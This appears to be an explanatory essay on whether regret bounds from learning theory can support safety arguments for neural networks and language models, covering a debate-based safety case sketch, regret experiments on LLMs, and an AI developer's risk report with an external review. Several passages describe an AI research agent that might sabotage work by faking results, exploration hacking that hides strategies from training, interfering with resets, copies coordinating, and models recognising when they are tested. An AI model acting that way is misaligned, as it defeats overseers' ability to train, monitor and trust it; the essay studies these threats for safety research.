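Every regret bound so far limits the losses of one particular procedure, and its proof relies on that procedure's steps, such as how IUCB discards parameter values or how E2D's estimator sets its odds. A different procedure can lose far more in the same worlds with the same data, so the bound gives no information about it unless someone also shows that the two procedures behave almost alike.

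The two would have to be extremely similar. Suppose a hospital trains a network to imitate an algorithm with a proved bound of $2\sqrt T$, and that after any history the two choose different doses with probability at most $\delta$. By round $t$, the chance that they have already diverged is at most $t\delta$. After that, nothing limits the difference, because the network may be treating patients in conditions that the algorithm would never have caused. With losses between 0 and 1, the network's expected extra loss is at most

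$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\,\delta\approx\frac{\delta T^2}{2}.$$

Over a million rounds, the algorithm's own bound is 2,000. For this formula to add no more than another 2,000, $\delta$ must be at most four in a billion. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 750 million test cases with no disagreements, and the tests would still cover only the kinds of history the hospital chose to include.

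Developers do not train language models to imitate any of these algorithms. A deployed model's weights also mostly stay fixed, so during use it can learn only from its context, the text in its current input. Suppose a model plays two slot machines in conversations of 1,000 rounds and remembers nothing between them. The lower bound on regret, $\sqrt{KT}/10$, then applies to each conversation separately and is about 4.5. Over a million rounds, or 1,000 conversations, the model's worst-case regret is at least about 4,500. For a learner that remembers every round, the lower bound is 141.

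Nobody knows the model's hypothesis class either. A hospital can ask whether E2D's class contains a true law because someone has written that class down. What a network can learn depends on its architecture, data and training settings together, and no one can yet describe this precisely enough to compare it with the hospital's patients. The match condition fails, and the hospital cannot check coverage.

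### Kosoy's case that deep learning already has a bound

Kosoy sees less of a divide between the theory and deep learning, and claimed in an exchange with Byrnes that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. On this view, deep reinforcement learning already satisfies such a bound, but researchers don't yet know which prior it holds for or how fast the regret shrinks. The claim is plausible because an algorithm that failed for every natural prior would keep performing badly even in simple, ordinary environments, and nobody would use it.

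The claim depends heavily on what "natural" means. An agent that always plays machine B has no Bayesian regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to B being better. Similarly, for any network, however flawed, one could construct a prior under which its behaviour is optimal. The claim is informative only if the prior can be described without referring to the network's behaviour.

As a lead, Kosoy cited work by Allen-Zhu and colleagues showing that three-layer networks trained on a fixed dataset can learn anything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth activations can express. This result gives an explicit class for prediction, but not for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that transformers, the networks behind most language models, may already be learning algorithms for the frugal universal prior. Studying them could then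 reveal the prior that Kosoy is looking for. Kosoy nevertheless gives this research a low priority, because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough might make AI more capable.

A theorem of this kind would need an assumption about the data as well as the network. A network that can learn to read handwritten digits can also memorise the same images with random labels, which teaches it nothing useful about new images. The architecture and training method are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Infra-Bayesianism might supply the missing assumption, that the world has regularities a small model can capture without specifying the rest. This would help explain how a network much smaller than the world can predict parts of it, but nobody has turned the idea into a theorem about networks.

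The theorem would also have to account for randomness in training. UK AISI points out that networks with identical architectures can learn qualitatively different solutions. Some memorise their data while others generalise, and some may develop deceptive tendencies while others use tools harmlessly. A bound would have to hold for nearly every training run, or come with a test to identify which kind of network a run has produced.

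Even if someone identified the prior, most of the hospital's conditions would remain unresolved. Regret that vanishes in the limit may still be very large over the life of a system, especially if the prior gives the true world little weight. The hospital would also have to deal with traps and choose a reward that measures what it cares about. A policy with low regret on the whole class can still fail outside it.

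One way to relax the coverage condition is an agnostic bound, which allows the true environment $\mu$ to lie outside the class $\mathcal H$ but charges for the distance $d$ between them:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,T)\le f(T)+c\,T\,d(\mu,\mathcal H).$$

Here $f$ grows more slowly than $T$, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $f(T)=2\sqrt T$ and $c\,d=0.001$. The bound is 2,000 plus 1,000 for a million rounds, and 20,000 plus 100,000 for a hundred million. A small mismatch between the class and the world therefore permits a small loss in every round forever. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that researchers have proved a bound of this form for agents that estimate the value of actions without modelling the world, and that infra-Bayesian laws can express the same guarantee.

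Knowing the prior would benefit safety because researchers could then examine how much weight it gives to the harmful hypotheses that worried Byrnes.

### A bound on the training process

Gradient descent has a well-known regret bound of its own. Suppose that in each round the learner sets its weights to $w_t$, sees a loss function $\ell_t$ and takes a small step downhill. If the loss functions are convex (bowl-shaped), a suitable step size gives

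$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w_t)-\min_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w)\;\le\;DG\sqrt T,$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between two allowed settings of the weights and $G$ is the steepest slope of any loss function. This holds for any sequence of convex losses, so it needs no hypothesis about the world at all.

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and without convexity the bound can fail. For example, the loss for a single weight might have two valleys, with minimums of 0.2 and 0. If the weight starts near the worse valley, gradient descent settles there and has a regret of 0.2 in every later round. An argument about training real networks therefore needs a separate reason to believe that training finds a good solution.

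In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what such an argument might look like. They describe it as the first safety case sketch to use theory about training techniques, rather than test results, as its central evidence. The sketch concerns an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. Developers send questions to an offline data centre, where the agent works for about 12 hours on what would take a person one to two weeks. The agent returns a report similar to a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

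The company trains the agent through debate. A "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims, and an "estimator" assigns each one a probability. A model that simulates human judgement decides the final disputes, and its decisions determine the rewards. The rules should make honesty the best strategy for both sides.

The safety case then needs four claims. Training must have brought the agent close to the equilibrium of this game, where neither side could do better by changing its policy. At that equilibrium, the agent must make mistakes in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases. Continued training during deployment must keep the error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$. Finally, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ must be too low to cause an unacceptable outcome in that setting.

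Continued training is where regret enters the argument. The agent's answers and actions remain subject to debate after deployment, and the company retrains the agent every $k$ steps. If the training objective were perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system would be of order $\rho k\sqrt T$, as in Christiano's calculation, where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost. Because debate itself makes errors, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of order

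$$\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

With $\rho=1$, $k=100$ and $\varepsilon'=0.001$, and ignoring constants, the first term is 100,000 over a million rounds and the second is 1,000. The second term becomes larger after ten billion rounds, and because of it the guaranteed average loss never falls below 0.001 per round. More frequent retraining reduces the first term, but only a more accurate debate process reduces the second.

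For their infra-Bayesian bounds, Appel and Kosoy assume that a law is true of the world and prove that their estimator stays close to it. Buhl and colleagues do not need such a law for their bound, but they have to assume that a trained network reaches a low error rate and that further training keeps it low. Their benchmark is more useful, though, because their agent has to come close to an aligned system, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has to match only what a law guarantees in the worst case, which may be unsafe.

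The evidence for the assumption about training is weak so far. Computers can quickly find the equilibrium of related games that fit into a table, but debate between language models is too large for one. Gradient descent may stop at a poor local solution, and UK AISI lists detecting this as an open problem for learning theory. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed check is to keep training the estimator against a fixed prover. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the model had not been avoiding successful strategies. Their sketch offers several ideas like this but no reliable method.

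The final claim depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The average run then has ten errors, and if errors were independent, the chance of 50 in one run would be less than one in a quintillion. But a model could have the same average error rate by making no errors in four runs out of five and taking 50 bad actions in the fifth. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and they need training to limit errors within each run. They also need the resets to stop errors from adding up across runs. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that its copies might coordinate without communicating.

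None of this works where one error could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late. One idea is to have the agent generate many candidate actions and use debate to evaluate them before it takes any. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", though they think better debate methods and ways to detect exploration hacking could make it much stronger.

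### Regret measured in language models

Another approach treats the trained model itself as the learner. Its weights stay fixed, but it can adapt to the results it sees in its context, so researchers can give it a decision problem and measure its regret. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Park and colleagues did this with several language models, including GPT-4. In each round, the model chose what to do and then saw the losses for all its options. This is easier than choosing between slot machines, where a player sees only the result from the machine they played.

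Some of the loss sequences changed arbitrarily, while others followed patterns with limited variation. Park and colleagues also had models play standard and randomly generated repeated games. Regret, measured against the best fixed choice in hindsight, grew more slowly than the number of rounds in the games and for a large portion of the loss sequences. But they also found simple cases in which GPT-4's regret did not grow this slowly.

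Such results can mislead, as the strategy "follow the leader" shows. It always picks the option with the lowest total loss so far. Suppose option A has a loss of 1 with probability 0.4 and option B with probability 0.6, independently in every round. Follow the leader soon settles on A, and its expected regret compared with always choosing A stays below 5, however many rounds it plays. It would look excellent in tests on random losses of this kind.

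Now suppose A loses 0.5 and B loses 0 in the first round. After that, B loses 1 in every even round, A loses 1 in every odd round, and the other option loses nothing. The option with the lower total is always the one about to lose, so follow the leader loses 1 in every round after the first. Over 1,000 rounds it loses about 1,000, while either option alone would have lost about 500. A regret bound has to cover this sequence as well as the random ones.

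With two options and losses of 0 or 1, there are about $10^{15}$ possible sequences of 25 rounds. If a model does well on all 1,000 sequences drawn at random, a researcher can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of sequences drawn the same way. That is useful if the hospital's cases resemble the test cases, but it doesn't limit the loss on a sequence chosen by an opponent. A finite test also can't establish how regret grows in the long run. Regret that appears to grow like $\sqrt T$ for 100 rounds may grow linearly once the history no longer fits into the model's context.

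Park and colleagues also offered a possible explanation for the low regret. If people's choices in the training data are roughly sensible but noisy, a model that learns to predict them may behave like a known algorithm that adds random noise to the totals and then follows the leader. The noise protects it against the alternating sequence because an opponent can no longer predict its choice. This explanation depends on assumptions about the training data and how people make decisions, so it doesn't guarantee low regret for any particular model.

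The researchers then trained networks directly to reduce regret. They proved that, for a very simple network with one attention layer, the best solution to this training problem can be a known low-regret algorithm. This comes close to meeting the match condition, because such a network provably carries out a procedure that already has a bound. The proof does not extend to a full language model, which has many layers and a different training objective. The losses in these experiments are also known numbers and do no permanent harm, whereas a hospital would have to establish the values condition and deal with irreversible mistakes.

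### Theory as guidance for design

A theory can also help engineers whose systems it does not strictly describe. Kosoy compares it to thermodynamics, where understanding heat, work and entropy helps people who design engines reason better, even when they do no calculations. Kosoy also expects theory to help researchers extrapolate from experiments, even if it cannot produce the numbers by itself.

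The bounds already suggest some design choices. In the term $\rho k\sqrt T$, halving either the retraining delay or the damage that a single decision can do halves the limit on harm. The theorems on asking for help suggest that a dosing system should pass unfamiliar patients to a doctor. A hospital could build this into a trained network, but the theorems would not cover a network that missed some unfamiliar cases. The hospital's evidence would have to come from testing how often the network fails to ask.

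This kind of guidance is most useful early. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises safety cases for AI alignment because they are mostly attempts to justify a system its developers have already built. In established safety engineering, engineers start the safety case during design and use it to help decide which hazards to remove.

UK AISI hopes that learning theory will eventually guide training while it is under way. If researchers could find a few measurable quantities that predict whether a network is about to develop harmful tendencies, a company could change the training before that happened. UK AISI's agenda also includes the question of whether theory can prove a limit on how quickly a model forgets its safety constraints during further training. Such a result would directly support the third claim in the debate sketch, but it concerns the dynamics of gradient descent, which the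 infra-Bayesian bounds do not address.

### What arguments about current models rest on

Developers already have to argue that their models are safe enough to use, and they do so without regret bounds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and a second, internal model. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The others concern monitoring and other measures that would limit the damage if the models were misaligned.

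Anthropic bases its claim about unnoticed misalignment on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the processes used to train these models, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. Together these support a stronger conclusion than any one alone, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Models that recognise when they are being tested could make both the behavioural assessment and the record of earlier models look better than they should. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, had raised the same concern in March in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

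In METR's October review of the newer argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

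The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change before publication.

An argument from limited capabilities weakens as models improve. Buhl and colleagues cite a proposed sequence in which developers first argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, then that their controls would stop it from causing one, and later that the model itself is trustworthy. METR's agreement still rests mainly on the first argument, while a theorem about training would belong to the last.

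Such a theorem could strengthen Anthropic's third reason, about how it trained the models. Anthropic now claims only that its training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unnoticed pervasive misalignment. It also warns that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is where Kosoy expects measurements without a theory to be least reliable. A helpful theorem would have to describe networks trained by gradient descent and show which tendencies their training produces, and the infra-Bayesian bounds do neither.
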